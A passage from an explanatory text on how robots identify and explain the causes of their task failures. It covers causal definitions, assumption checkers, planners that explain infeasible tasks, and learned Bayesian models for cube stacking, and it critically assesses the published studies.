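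*Kaspar Causally Explains* (Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues, 2022) applies a definition of this kind to Kaspar, a humanoid robot for children with autism. In one game, Kaspar asks a child to show it a picture of an animal. If Kaspar can't see the picture, a program works out why, so that the robot can say, for example, "I cannot see the animal, because my eyes are covered." In one case, Kaspar is asleep and the picture is also too far away. The program uses an older form of the definition, which lets it test the case where Kaspar is awake, so sleep and distance count as two separate causes. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, they would be two parts of one cause.

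For a child playing the game, this difference hardly matters. Kaspar gives only one explanation at a time, to avoid overwhelming the child, and the program picks it using a ranking drawn up by experts. If the child fixes that problem and Kaspar still can't see the picture, the program works out the causes again. The same approach would also handle the gearbox robot's blocked view and distant bin, but the robot would fail a second time before both problems were fixed.

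A human operator entered the value of every variable with a keyboard, so Kaspar did not detect for itself that the picture was too far away. Twenty doctoral students and staff at the researchers' universities watched 16 videos of the explanations and rated the explanations above neutral on all eight questions, including whether they were useful and accurate. No children took part, and the study did not compare the causal explanations with any others.

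### Choosing among true causes

The philosopher David Lewis described explaining an event as "providing information about its causal history". But even a short failure has a very long causal history, and people want only part of it. Marfil and colleagues point out that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened in this case and not in others. An answer that makes this comparison is called a contrastive explanation. Miller argues that explanations of AI systems should take this form, even when the person asking doesn't state the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that the answer should name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative.

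This rule gives different causes for the same failure. Suppose a box is in front of the gearbox robot's low-mounted camera, and the robot stops at the bin.

- "Why did it fail today when it worked yesterday?" The camera was just as low yesterday, but the box was not there. The answer is the box.
- "Why did it fail when the robot next to it worked?" There is a box in front of that robot too, but its camera sits higher. The answer is the low camera.
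- "Why did it stop instead of trying the other bin?" The answer is that nobody wrote a fallback branch for the other bin.

A robot that does not know which comparison its listener has in mind has to guess or ask. The method in *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) avoids this problem by always comparing the failure with the nearest alternative in which the robot would have succeeded.

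Without a stated alternative, people tend to compare a failure with what normally happens. If somebody pushes the bin to the edge of the table and the robot's narrow camera view no longer covers it, both the push and the narrow view pass the but-for test, but most people would name the push as the cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that the rules of a causal model cannot account for such judgments, and added a ranking of situations by normality. In a later version by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a candidate counts as a cause only if the imagined situation without it is at least as normal as the real one. The push meets this condition because the bin's usual place is more normal than the edge of the table, but the narrow view fails it because a robot with a different camera is less normal than the robot as it is.

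The most unusual cause of a failure may be useless to a helper. Suppose a robot can't see the screws because low winter sun is causing glare through a window that has never had a blind. The sun is the unusual cause, but a coworker should hear about the window because she can hang a blind. An engineer who asks why the robot failed only this afternoon should hear about the sun.

### Where to stop in a chain

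A robot is stacking cubes, and the tower falls because one cube was off its mark. The cube was off its mark because the gripper had closed to one side of it. The gripper did so because the camera was out of calibration, and the camera was out of calibration because a technician had missed its maintenance. If there were no other faults, each of these four causes passes the but-for test and has responsibility 1, so the robot cannot use the formal definition to choose which one to name first.

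The proximate cause is the one closest to the failure, here the misplaced cube. People often ask for the root cause instead. This is better understood as the earliest cause that the explainer has reason to name, usually to guide a repair, than as the real cause at the start of the chain. This chain has no natural beginning. For example, the technician may have missed the maintenance because she was ill, and she may have caught the illness from her son.

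| Cause | Possible repair | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cube off its mark | Straighten the cube by hand | The next cube will be off too |
| Gripper to one side | Shift the arm's target to compensate | The shift may be wrong elsewhere on the table |
| Camera out of calibration | Recalibrate it | It may drift again unnoticed |
| Maintenance missed | Set a reminder for the technician | The camera is still out of calibration today |

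The last row shows why tracing a failure further back is not always better. It is too late to do last month's maintenance on time, and a reminder will not straighten the next cube. The person at the table needs to know about the calibration, or at least whom to call about it, while the manager needs to know about the maintenance. In either case, the robot can stop explaining once it has named a cause that the listener can change and whose repair will keep the failure from recurring right away.

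It should also test each earlier cause against the final failure, not only against the next event in the chain. Suppose a low battery makes the robot take the shorter of two routes to the bin, sunlight on that route dazzles its camera, and it parks badly. The longer route is just as sunny. Under Lewis's theory of causation, the low battery is a cause of the bad parking because a chain of but-for links connects them. But the robot would have parked just as badly with a full battery, so telling the coworker to charge it would waste her time.

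### Does the answer depend on the model?

A critic could object that an engineer can get whatever answer she likes by choosing the variables. Suppose she leaves *S* and *R* out of her model of the blocked view and the distant bin, and writes only that the task fails if *V* = 1 or *D* = 1. The distance, which was not a cause before, is now half of a joint cause, even though nothing in the workshop has changed. Chockler and Halpern themselves say that the rules of a model are typically obvious but the choice of variables may not be.

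Halpern replies that the variables should reflect what the analyst cares about. He gives several examples in which adding a variable for how an event came about changes the answer, and he regards this as an advantage. His reply is fairly convincing for the gearbox robot. The smaller model leaves out the fact that the arm never moved, which is why people blame the box. A robot that records the result of every step already has the values of *S* and *R*, so an engineer would need a good reason to omit them. She can also publish her model, so that a colleague who disagrees can point to the variable or rule he thinks is wrong.

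The third row of the table for that case is harder to defend. In it, the view is clear and the bin is out of reach, yet the reach does not fail. The real robot could not produce this combination, because it would find the screw, reach for it and fail. Chockler and Halpern noticed the same oddity in the story of the bottle, where the analyst must imagine that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. Ko warns that a verdict becomes weaker the further the imagined run departs from the real one. An analyst who excludes impossible combinations will again find that the view and the distance are a joint cause.

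No definition has settled such disputes. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys six approaches and concludes that none can fully reduce causation to something simpler. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that his is useful.

### Do people need the cause or the remedy?

A coworker at the bin wants to know what to do and may not care what counts as an actual cause. When the view is blocked and the bin is too far away, the actual cause gives her only half the answer. She needs the last row of the table, which shows that the smallest set of changes that would let the robot succeed is to clear the view and move the bin closer. One could conclude that robots should report remedies instead of causes.

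The objection is right about what the message should contain, but causes still matter, because to work out the remedy, the robot needs information about how the failure depends on the view and the distance. The engineer read both the actual cause and the full repair from the same causal model. A remedy found by trial and error can also hide a fault. If restarting the robot happens to clear an error in the camera driver, the coworker will learn to restart it every morning, and nobody will repair the driver.

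Some questions about a past failure remain after the problem is fixed. If the failure damaged a gearbox, the company may want to know whether the box or the position of the bin was to blame, even after somebody has moved both the box and the bin.

The robot could tell the coworker both what caused the failure and what else needs fixing: "I could not find a screw because something is blocking my camera. The bin is also too far away for me to reach." To give the first sentence, the robot must be able to distinguish a blocked view from an empty bin. The second requires the distance to the bin, but the program stopped before the arm needed that distance, and the camera that would normally measure it is blocked.

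## Finding causes by checking the robot's assumptions

A robot can distinguish a blocked view from an empty bin if its program tests for each. Every action works only under certain conditions, which its programmer assumed, knowingly or not, would hold. "Pick screw", for example, works only if the screw stays where the camera found it. If the robot checks and finds that the screw has moved, it has a possible cause of the failure.

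The test shows only that a condition did not hold, so it can't establish by itself that this caused the failure. For example, somebody may have pushed the bin two centimetres towards the robot, but the arm could still have reached every screw.

### Checks before, during and after an action

LeMasurier and colleagues put such tests into the behavior tree itself, as nodes that they call assumption checkers. Their "detect screw" subtree contains three actions and six checkers, laid out roughly like this:

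```
Retry (up to 3 attempts)
└── Reactive sequence
    ├── check: camera images are up to date (during all actions)
    ├── action 1
    ├── action 2
    ├── check after action 2
    ├── check before action 3
    ├── action 3
    ├── check after action 3
    ├── check after action 3
    └── check after action 3
```

The reactive sequence repeats the camera check while the actions run. If the images freeze, the robot can stop instead of looking for screws in an old picture. The check before action 3 tests a precondition. The checks after actions 2 and 3 test whether each action had its intended effect, which EvoPlan, for example, assumes. When an assumption does not hold, the retry node runs the subtree again, as it does after a failed action.

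The checkers also supply the words of the explanation. Each robot in LeMasurier and colleagues' study filled in a fixed sentence. For an empty bin, the three versions of the program would produce these messages:

| Program | Template | Message |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | I could not complete my task. | I could not complete my task. |
| Plain tree | I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [failed action]. | I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw. |
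| Tree with checkers | [Checker's description] so I will not be able to [subgoal]. | There are no screws in the bin so I will not be able to pick screw. |

For example, an engineer might write the description "There are no screws in the bin" for such a checker. The coworker would then know she has to refill the bin. In LeMasurier and colleagues' online study, more viewers identified the cause when the robot had checkers.

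With the tree that has checkers, the robot can give its message before any action has failed, so the message is a prediction ("I will not be able to"). For example, a checker that monitors the bin's position lets the robot stop and explain as soon as somebody moves the bin.

However, an engineer wrote the description in advance and attached it to a test, and the robot plays it whenever the test fails, without working out whether the bin is empty. The description can therefore go beyond what the test measured. Suppose the test only checks whether the detection software found at least one screw. It will fail both when the bin is empty and when a box blocks the camera, and in both cases the robot will announce that there are no screws in the bin. This message is worse than "I was not able to detect screw", which is at least true in both cases. To justify the description, the robot would have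 to establish that it can see into the bin and that nothing is there.

### From predicting failures to explaining them

Alvika Gautam and Jacob Crandall, who developed the checkers with LeMasurier, had earlier used similar checks to let a robot predict whether it would succeed. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) call this method assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Engineers list what each of the robot's decision-making algorithms assumes about its inputs and outputs, then write a check for each assumption.

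This approach was tried on a simulated robot that drives through a maze to its charger under an overhead camera. The mapping software assumes that the images contain little noise and that only the charger is red. The route planner assumes that nothing except the robot moves, and the controller assumes that the robot drives straight at the expected speed. There are also assumptions about results. For example, the map should show stationary objects in the same place each time, and the robot should approach the charger at the expected rate.

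Write *X*(*t*) for the results of all the checks up to time *t*. The robot estimates how long the whole task will take as

*p*(*t*) = *f*( *p̂*(*t*), *X*(*t*) )

Here *p̂*(*t*) is the time the task should take if every assumption holds, and *f* corrects it using the checks. The program finds the 15 moments from earlier runs that most resemble the present one and looks up how much longer those runs took than expected. If the task should take 100 seconds, and a similar earlier run took one and a half times as long as expected, the estimate from that run is 150 seconds.

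Gautam and colleagues varied the camera's noise and distortion and the speed and drift of the wheels, with 41 runs in each of four mazes. The more violations the checks detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The robot could also use earlier runs from two of the mazes to predict fairly well whether it would reach the charger in time in the other two, even near the start of a run.

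A robot can make such predictions without knowing what caused a failure. If four assumptions fail in one slow run, the correlations don't show which of the four slowed the robot down.

### Several violations at once

Gautam and colleagues found that when an assumption about the sensors or motors failed, assumptions about the results often failed too. They describe these failed assumptions about results as symptoms. For example, camera noise often made the robot's checks indicate that its wheels were malfunctioning when only the camera was at fault. If the robot listed every violation without separating causes from symptoms, a technician might replace a working motor.

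Reporting only one violation doesn't solve the problem either, because a sequence of checks stops at the first failure. If the robot's view is blocked and the bin is also too far away, the robot will report whichever condition the engineer happened to check first.

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich have the robot list every violated assumption and then calculate which one most affects its chance of success. Their simulated robot arranges nine blocks on a table. They trained a program on 47 attempts, 31 of them successful, to estimate the probability of success from the results of the assumption checks. During one later attempt, five assumptions were violated and the estimate was about 0.05. The program then reversed the result of one check, as if the blocks had been positioned so the robot could grip them, and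 the estimate rose to 0.75. The robot included this in its explanation.

This resembles the but-for test, and it narrows five candidates down to one. But the program changes only an input to a statistical model, not anything on the table. The model learned which check results usually accompany success. If camera noise makes both the camera check and the wheel check fail, the model will associate a failed wheel check with failure. Switching that check to a pass may then raise the estimated chance of success considerably, even though the wheels were never the problem.

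A few steps later in the same attempt, the estimate did rise to about 0.75, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the blocks having become grippable. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model produced both figures. Cao and colleagues also judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on other people. They admit that names such as "hasPossession" mean something to them because they invented the names.

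Reversing one check at a time can also miss a joint cause. If a blocked view and a distant bin are each enough to stop the robot, reversing only one of them still leaves it stopped. Cao and colleagues' template can include several reversed assumptions. With five violations there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to try, which is easy for a computer, but with 20 there are more than a million.

### Violations that make no difference

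If a robot stops as soon as an assumption fails, there may be no way to tell whether the assumption mattered. Suppose a checker requires the bin to stay exactly where the camera found it, and a coworker nudges the bin by a few millimetres. The robot stops and reports that it will not be able to pick a screw. The gripper might still have closed on the screw, but the arm never moved, so the record contains no evidence either way.

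The engineer could loosen the check to allow a centimetre of movement, but to choose the tolerance well, she needs runs in which the robot carried on after the violation. Gautam and colleagues' robot carries on, so its records include violations in both successful and failed runs. The gearbox robot could do the same during testing, when a missed screw does little harm, and stop at violations once it is in service. Even during testing, it should stop for some violations, such as the camera freezing while people are near the arm.

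### Missing and mistaken checks

Checkers, like the steps of a finer tree, cover only conditions that somebody thought of and the robot can test. LeMasurier and colleagues staged three failures: an empty bin, a moved bin and a caddy out of reach. The robot's checkers covered all three, so the study doesn't show how often checkers would identify the cause of an unplanned failure. Gautam and colleagues knew that their mapping software relied on the overhead camera being in the right place and pointing straight down, but they didn't write a check for this because it was too difficult. If somebody had knocked the camera, the map might have been wrong and the robot might have strayed from its path, and no check would have identified the camera as the cause.

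Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, added progress checks partly for this reason. The checks measure, for example, how fast the robot has been moving or how much of the distance it has covered. They can reveal trouble from a cause that nobody listed, so they help predict failure. But they explain a failure no better than the name of the failed action does, since "I am moving too slowly" could be due to a worn motor, a soft carpet or a bad map.

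Checks can also be wrong, because they depend on sensors and have assumptions of their own. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has six checks and each gives a false alarm in 1% of runs, independently of the others. At least one will then give a false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% of runs. If real violations occur in 5% of runs and the checks catch them all, roughly half of the runs with an alarm will contain no real violation. Because even rare false alarms add up, an engineer should be wary of adding a check for every condition she can think of.

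Averaging over time helps with brief errors. Cao, Gautam and colleagues combine each new result with the earlier ones:

new score = 0.3 × old score + 0.7 × latest result

If 1 stands for a violation and 0 for none, a single false alarm gives averaged scores of 0.7, 0.21 and 0.06 at successive steps, while a lasting violation gives 0.7, 0.91 and 0.97. Both start at 0.7, so the robot needs at least one more step to tell them apart. Averaging does not correct a check that is wrong in the same way every time, such as one that mistakes the bin's green floor for a missing bin.

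### The labor of writing checks

Gautam and colleagues wrote 1,100 lines of code to make their robot sense, plan and drive, and more than 2,700 for the checks and the prediction program. A company that builds gearboxes may reasonably ask whether its engineers should spend that time making the robot fail less often. Gautam and colleagues raise this question themselves but suspect, without having tested it, that engineers don't entirely have to choose between writing checks and making the robot more reliable. Programmers who write tests alongside their code often produce better code in less time, and writing down a robot's assumptions might have a similar effect.

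They did find that a robot can predict success with fewer checks. After a tenth of the task, each group of checks they tested alone (those on the sensors, for example, or those on the results) predicted success about as well as the full set. But this finding applies only to prediction, where a symptom can be as useful as a cause. A robot that checks only whether it is approaching its charger may correctly predict that it will be late, but it can't tell a technician to clean the camera. An engineer who wants explanations should choose checks that separate causes with different repairs, even if those checks don't improve the prediction.

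LeMasurier and colleagues inserted their checkers by hand and planned to use machine learning to match checkers to tasks. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, by Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, presents a related system that automatically builds a formal description of what a robot's skills can do from sensor data, including mishaps such as a fork slipping from the gripper onto the floor. The system uses this description for planning, not to monitor the robot for violations. The description could still give an engineer a first list of conditions to check, if the data include the circumstances in which the skills fail.

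### Task planners that reject a request

A planner needs less extra work of this kind, because it cannot plan without a list of conditions. If the planner finds no solution, a program can search that list for the conditions responsible.

Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013), in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, do this for tasks written in simple English sentences. Their software translates the sentences into logic and tries to construct a control program guaranteed to carry out the task. A task can be impossible in two ways. It is unsatisfiable if the robot can't complete it under any circumstances, for example if the instructions are to visit the porch and never to enter it. It is unrealizable if something in the surroundings could prevent the robot from completing it. A robot told to patrol a house may usually succeed, but it will fail if somebody closes a door it has to go through.

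The main example is a game of hide-and-seek whose instructions contain a flaw that is hard to spot. The robot counts until it hears a whistle, then looks for the other player, and hides after finding her. The instructions forbid it to count and hide at the same time, but nothing rules out the robot finding her while it is still counting. It would then have to start hiding because it has found her and keep counting because nobody has blown the whistle. The software highlights the faulty sentences and also offers a game in which the user plays the robot and the computer controls the surroundings to try to defeat it.

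In *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, also from 2013, Raman and Kress-Gazit narrow the conflict down further. Their program removes requirements one at a time, testing after each removal whether the task is still impossible. It puts a requirement back only if removing it makes the task possible. One example is a hospital robot that must start in a closet, carry meals from the kitchen to all the patient rooms and stay out of public rooms. If every route from the kitchen crosses a public lobby, the program drops the starting point and keeps the other two requirements.

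For *n* requirements, this takes *n* tests, but it finds only one conflict at a time. If the request contains two unrelated conflicts, the task stays impossible while the program removes the first, so the answer includes only the second. The user then repairs the second conflict and gets another refusal because the first remains.

Such an answer explains why the software rejected the task. The conflicting requirements are a cause in the sense that, if they are the only conflict, dropping any one of them would have made the task possible. But the robot has not moved, and nothing has gone wrong in the hospital. The user learns that her request was infeasible, and she can change it. If the robot later spills a meal on a permitted route, the same method cannot explain the spill, because the request was feasible and something other than conflicting requirements caused the failure.

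Raman, Lignos and colleagues, in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, let users without technical training give such tasks and receive the feedback in ordinary language. Pacheck and colleagues' system names the conflict and also suggests new skills that would make the task possible. Usually the robot's engineers, rather than a coworker, would have to add these skills.

### Motion planners that fail to find a path

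A motion planner can be given an unsolvable problem halfway through a task, so a coworker often sees the failure. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues built a planner that looks for the constraints preventing a solution. After a failure, it solves the problem again with every possible subset of the constraints, looking for a solution that avoids collisions, keeps as many constraints as possible, stays close to the target and requires little movement.

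In one simulated test, the planner found no way for a robot to grasp a water tap. The explanation was that the robot could grasp it if the tap were 15 centimetres from its actual position and the robot ignored a limit on how far it may move between successive points of its path. This identifies conditions that made the planner fail, but somebody still has to work out what can be changed, for example whether the robot could park closer to the tap.

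Testing every subset becomes slow as the number of constraints grows. The answer also depends on how the engineer weighs the criteria. If she gives little weight to the number of constraints kept, the planner may drop one unnecessarily because the resulting movement is shorter, and the answer would then include a condition that made no difference.

Sometimes the planner failed even though the request was feasible. In another test, the arm had to move from above a table to below it. The planner works by improving a first guess. It started with a straight line between the two positions and got stuck. When Brandão and colleagues had it try random first guesses instead, it found a path. The cause was in the software, so moving the table would have been unnecessary. Three of the 29 roboticists who reviewed the explanations said that a planner should try several first guesses anyway.

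The user has to choose between the two kinds of explanation, because the planner does not determine which applies. If she had asked about constraints after the failure at the table, the planner might have reported that the target was in the wrong place, since a position above the table is easy to reach. It would be safer to try new first guesses before attributing the failure to the constraints. Even then, if none of the guesses works, the planner reports only that the problem is "unfeasible or hard".

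## Finding causes with a model of actions and outcomes

An assumption checker compares a measurement with a limit, but for some actions nobody knows the limit. When a robot drops one cube onto another, for example, an offset of a centimetre or two may be harmless from a low height but make the cube bounce off from a greater height, so no single tolerance is right. A program can instead learn from thousands of attempts how often each combination of conditions leads to success. After a failure, it can look up which change would have made success likely.

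### Learning from random attempts

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated 20,000 attempts to drop a five-centimetre cube onto another of the same size. For each attempt, their program randomly chose the upper cube's offset from the centre in two horizontal directions (up to 3 cm), the drop height (0.4 to 10 cm) and the colours of both cubes. It then recorded whether the upper cube stayed on top.

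The program can learn causes because the colours are chosen at random. Any difference between red and blue cubes that is too large to be chance must therefore be an effect of colour. In the same way, an engineer could switch the air conditioning on at random times to test whether it makes a robot fail.

The program stores what it learns as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables with arrows into *Xᵢ* are its parents, *Πᵢ*. To get the probability of a complete set of values, the program multiplies one factor per variable:

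*P*(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*Xᵢ* | *Πᵢ*)

The program learned the network in two steps. First, it used statistical tests to find out which variables depend on each other. Success turned out to depend on both offsets and the height, but not on the colours. With *x* and *y* for the offsets, *h* for the height, *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the colours and *s* for success, the formula becomes

*P*(*x*, *y*, *h*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *s*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*) *P*(*h*) *P*(*c*₁) *P*(*c*₂) *P*(*s* | *x*, *y*, *h*)

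Second, the program filled in the tables by counting, which was possible because it had already divided each offset into five intervals and the height into seven. The table for success therefore has 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 combinations, with about 114 simulated attempts for each. If the colours had mattered, the four possible colours of each cube would have raised the number to 2,800 combinations, with only about seven attempts each.

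The simulator only has to record whether each attempt succeeded, which it can do without human help. According to *Why did I fail?*, the network that Das and colleagues trained to write explanations needed 2,100 moments labelled with the cause of the failure, covering six causes. Somebody must already know the possible causes to produce such labels.

### The nearest setting that would have worked

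In one example, the robot drops a cube from 5 cm with a sideways offset of 1.5 cm, and the cube falls off. The table gives this setting a 0.58 chance of success. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro count a setting as good enough if its predicted chance of success is above 0.8, a threshold they chose by hand.

To find an explanation, the program runs a breadth-first search. It begins with the settings that are one step away from the failed one, where a step moves one variable to a neighbouring interval. If none of them passes the threshold, it tries the settings that are two steps away, and so on, and it stops at the first that passes. In this example, two settings pass after a single step:

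| Setting | Sideways offset | Drop height | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.6 to 1.8 cm | 4.5 to 5.9 cm | 0.58 |
| Lower drop | 0.6 to 1.8 cm | 3.2 to 4.5 cm | 0.91 |
| Smaller offset | Within 0.6 cm of centre | 4.5 to 5.9 cm | Above 0.8 |

The search reached the lower drop first, so the robot's explanation was "The upper cube was stacked too high." If the search had tried the offset first, the explanation would have named the offset. *Why did I fail?* acknowledges that both explanations are correct and that the search order determines which one the robot gives. That order doesn't depend on what the listener can change. A technician who can realign the gripper but can't alter the drop height needs to hear about the offset.

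The choice also depends on how finely the designer divided each variable. With 14 height intervals instead of seven, the search might have needed two steps to reach a safe height. It would then have stopped at the smaller offset, and the robot would have given a different explanation even though the physics was the same.

Sometimes no single change is enough. For a cube dropped from 8 cm and 2 cm off centre, the program predicted no chance of success. The nearest good setting differed in both height and position, so the explanation was that the cube was "stacked too high and too far to the front".

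### From success rates to one failure

The figures 0.58 and 0.91 are averages over many attempts, but the robot has to explain a single attempt. For a similar reason, Marfil and colleagues place the method on the "doing" step of the ladder of causation rather than the "imagining" step, even though its explanations compare a failure with an attempt that never took place.

Even so, the averages are informative about a single failure. Of 100 attempts at the failed setting, 42 would fail, and of 100 from the lower height, 9 would. If the 42 failures were repeated with only the height changed, at most 9 would fail again, so the lower height would have prevented at least 33 of them, or 79%. If the simulated rates are right, the height was very probably a cause of this failure, but we cannot tell from the rates whether this particular attempt would have failed from the lower height too.

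The argument is much weaker when the two rates are close. Suppose the failed setting had a predicted success rate of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.82. In 100 attempts, we would expect 25 failures at the first setting and 18 at the second. Up to 18 of the 25 failures might therefore have happened anyway, so the change is certain to have prevented only 7 of them, or 28%. The search would still report the neighbour, because 0.82 is above the threshold.

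A failure whose cause is outside the model is a worse problem. Suppose the robot drops a cube from a low height, exactly in the centre, and fails because somebody bumps the table. The published search starts with the neighbours of the failed setting, without first checking whether the failed setting already had a high enough predicted chance of success. It could stop at a neighbour slightly to the right, and the robot would explain that a centred cube was too far to the left. An engineer could avoid this by having the robot check the failed setting first. If the predicted chance of success there is already high, the robot should report that none of the conditions in its model is likely to be the cause.

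### What the 70% score measures

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the simulated success rates on two real robots, a one-armed service robot and an industrial arm with a suction gripper. Each robot made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 settings. They scored the match between predicted and measured rates at 71% for the service robot and 69% for the industrial arm.

A score of 70% means that the two success rates at each setting were roughly 30 percentage points apart on average, not that 70% of explanations were right. Some of that gap is due to chance, because five attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a robot's true success rate at some setting is 50%, its rate over five attempts will differ from that by about 19 points on average.

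A gap of 30 points is still a problem for the example, since it is almost as large as the difference between 0.58 and 0.91. The simulation was also least accurate for high drops. The real cubes began to fall at lower heights than the simulation predicted, around 2 or 3.5 cm. The "lower drop" in the example is from 3.2 to 4.5 cm, so a real cube might have fallen from there too. The two robots' results agreed better with each other, at 85%, which suggests that much of the error came from the simulation rather than from either robot.

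In a second task, a robot dropped a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass. The researchers simulated 800,000 drops, and the score on the real robot was 72%. The model greatly overestimated how often the ball would land in the plate, perhaps because the real plate was not perfectly flat. In both tasks, the researchers used real attempts to test the predicted rates, but they did not compare the explanations with an independent diagnosis of why each cube or ball had missed.

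### Causes in earlier actions

A tower may fall when a robot adds the third cube because it placed the first one badly. To explain such failures, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) trains a network on the offsets, heights and results of three successive drops. To prevent failures, the program looks up the network's predicted chance of success before each drop. If this is below a threshold, the program searches for the nearest setting that meets the threshold and moves the cube there.

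In simulation with a single cube, 74% of 40,000 attempts failed without corrections and 1.9% failed with them, so the program prevented 97% of failures. It also predicted failure for about 42% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With cubes, these false alarms do little harm because they only lead to an unnecessary adjustment. Diehl's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Interpretable Methods for Handling Robot Task Failures* (2025), gives a slightly lower prevention rate of 95%.

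For towers of three cubes on a base, the results were less clear:

| Corrections | Towers that failed | Failures prevented | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | – | – |
| Network trained on the first drop, applied to each | 18% | 78% | 40,000 |
| Network trained on all three drops | 20% | 75% | 800,000 |

The larger network needed 20 times as much data and prevented slightly fewer failures. It predicted that 98% of towers would fall, and its predictions were correct for 82.4% of all towers, only slightly better than the 80.9% it would have scored by always predicting failure. The prevented failures may therefore have come more from moving cubes towards the centre than from recognising which towers were in danger. The researchers compared their corrections with no correction, but not with a rule of always centring the cube.

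Unlike the network trained on single drops, the larger network can trace a failure to an earlier action. In one example, each of the three cubes is 1 cm off the one below it along both horizontal axes. The single-drop network detects no error in any of the drops. The larger network predicts a 0.40 probability of success for the tower, which rises to 0.88 if the first cube is closer to the centre, so the explanation is "The first cube was stacked too far to the right." On a real robot, the tower fell at the third cube in all three attempts with the original positions, and stood in all three attempts when only the first cube was moved.

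A rough calculation suggests why the robot should name the first cube as the cause, even though each cube was offset equally from what was beneath it. In each direction, the three cubes are 1, 2 and 3 cm from the centre of the base, so their combined centre of weight is at 2 cm, and the edge of the base is at 2.5 cm. Centring the first cube also shifts the two above it and brings the centre of weight to 1 cm. Centring only the second brings it to 1.33 cm, and centring only the third to 1.67 cm. All three offsets contributed to the fall, but correcting the first helps most.

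In the other published example, the first cube is 2 cm too far to the right, and the tower falls when the robot adds the second or third. The correction moves the first cube to the left, as expected, but according to the published figures it also shifts the cube slightly off centre in the other direction. This can hardly help, and the explanation doesn't mention it. The shift may be a misprint, or some combinations may have had too few samples for a reliable rate.

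Each additional cause multiplies the number of combinations in the table, so the need for data limits how far back such a model can trace causes. Diehl later developed ways to reuse probabilities learned in one task for a similar one. He also extended the approach to a mobile robot, predicting how competent it would seem to people and changing its behavior accordingly. People's ratings of its competence rose by 72%, but this tested improvements to the robot's behavior, not explanations of its failures.

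### What the designer supplies

The learning program can identify which variables matter only from among those the designer chose. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro included the colour of the cubes, which made no difference, but left out the slope of the table and the friction between the cubes. If a tilted table causes a failure, the search can still only choose an explanation from the offsets and height.

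The designer also chooses the range of conditions, and that choice changed what the program learned. For the towers, the researchers sampled mostly low drops to better balance successes and failures. The resulting network had no arrow from height to success, because small differences in height had no measurable effect. A robot using this network would never give the height of the drop as the reason for a fall, although the earlier network, trained on drops from up to 10 cm, included height as a cause.

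Sometimes the designer has to draw part of the diagram. In the task with the ball, the program found four connections among the container's type, size, height and curvature, but couldn't determine the direction of the arrows. The data show that glasses tend to be tall, but not whether being a glass makes a container tall or being tall makes it a glass. The answer is obvious to a person, so the researchers set the directions by hand, and *Why did I fail?* assumes from then on that the diagram is correct. But an engineer who models a less familiar process, such as how a motor's temperature and current affect each other, might well get a direction wrong.

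### Why was the gripper there?

If a robot explains that it dropped the cube too far to the left, a technician will want to know why the gripper was there, because the repair depends on the cause. The camera may be out of calibration, a joint may be loose, or somebody may have moved the lower cube.

The simulation cannot answer her question. The program chooses the offset at random, so nothing else influences it. Researchers can therefore read the arrow from offset to success as causal, but the data contain no causes of the offset itself. The simulation did not even include a robot, and the cubes fell from positions that the program had set. To learn why grippers end up off centre, the researchers would have to simulate the camera and the arm as well, and vary the calibration and the joints at random.

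The method also requires the true offset. The researchers chose it in the experiments, but a robot in a workshop would have to measure it, perhaps with the same camera that caused the error. If the calibration is 1.5 cm off, the robot may record that it released the cube exactly in the centre. The search then starts from the wrong setting and gives the wrong explanation, even if the table of success rates is perfect.

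"Too far to the left" is still more useful than "I could not stack the cube", because the technician can rule out the height of the drop and knows what to measure.

### Building the model from a behavior tree

Love and colleagues take much of their causal model from the robot's program, so they do not need thousands of attempts to learn it. A behavior tree specifies some causes exactly, through its rules for when each child of a sequence or fallback runs. Their software turns these rules into arrows between variables that represent whether each node ran, what it returned and, for actions, what it decided to do.

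The rest of the model comes from the designer's description of the variables, and the robot stores their values as it works. If a value changes during a tick, the model contains a separate variable for each version. Otherwise, a node that reads the bin's position and then updates it would create a loop.

A person asks why one thing happened and not another, for example why the robot stopped instead of retrying. The program restores the stored situation and considers every variable that could have influenced the event. It changes one variable at a time, recomputes whatever depends on it and checks whether the alternative would have happened. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs, then larger combinations. Unlike the search for the nearest successful drop, it returns every explanation with the fewest changes instead of stopping at the first.

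The blocked view and the distant bin show what this search would find. Take a sequence of "detect screw" and "pick screw", in which the first needs a clear view and the second a bin within reach. Why did the sequence fail instead of succeeding? No single change is enough, so the search goes on to pairs and finds four that would work:

- a clear view and a closer bin
- a clear view and a successful "pick screw"
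- a successful "detect screw" and a closer bin
- a successful "detect screw" and a successful "pick screw"

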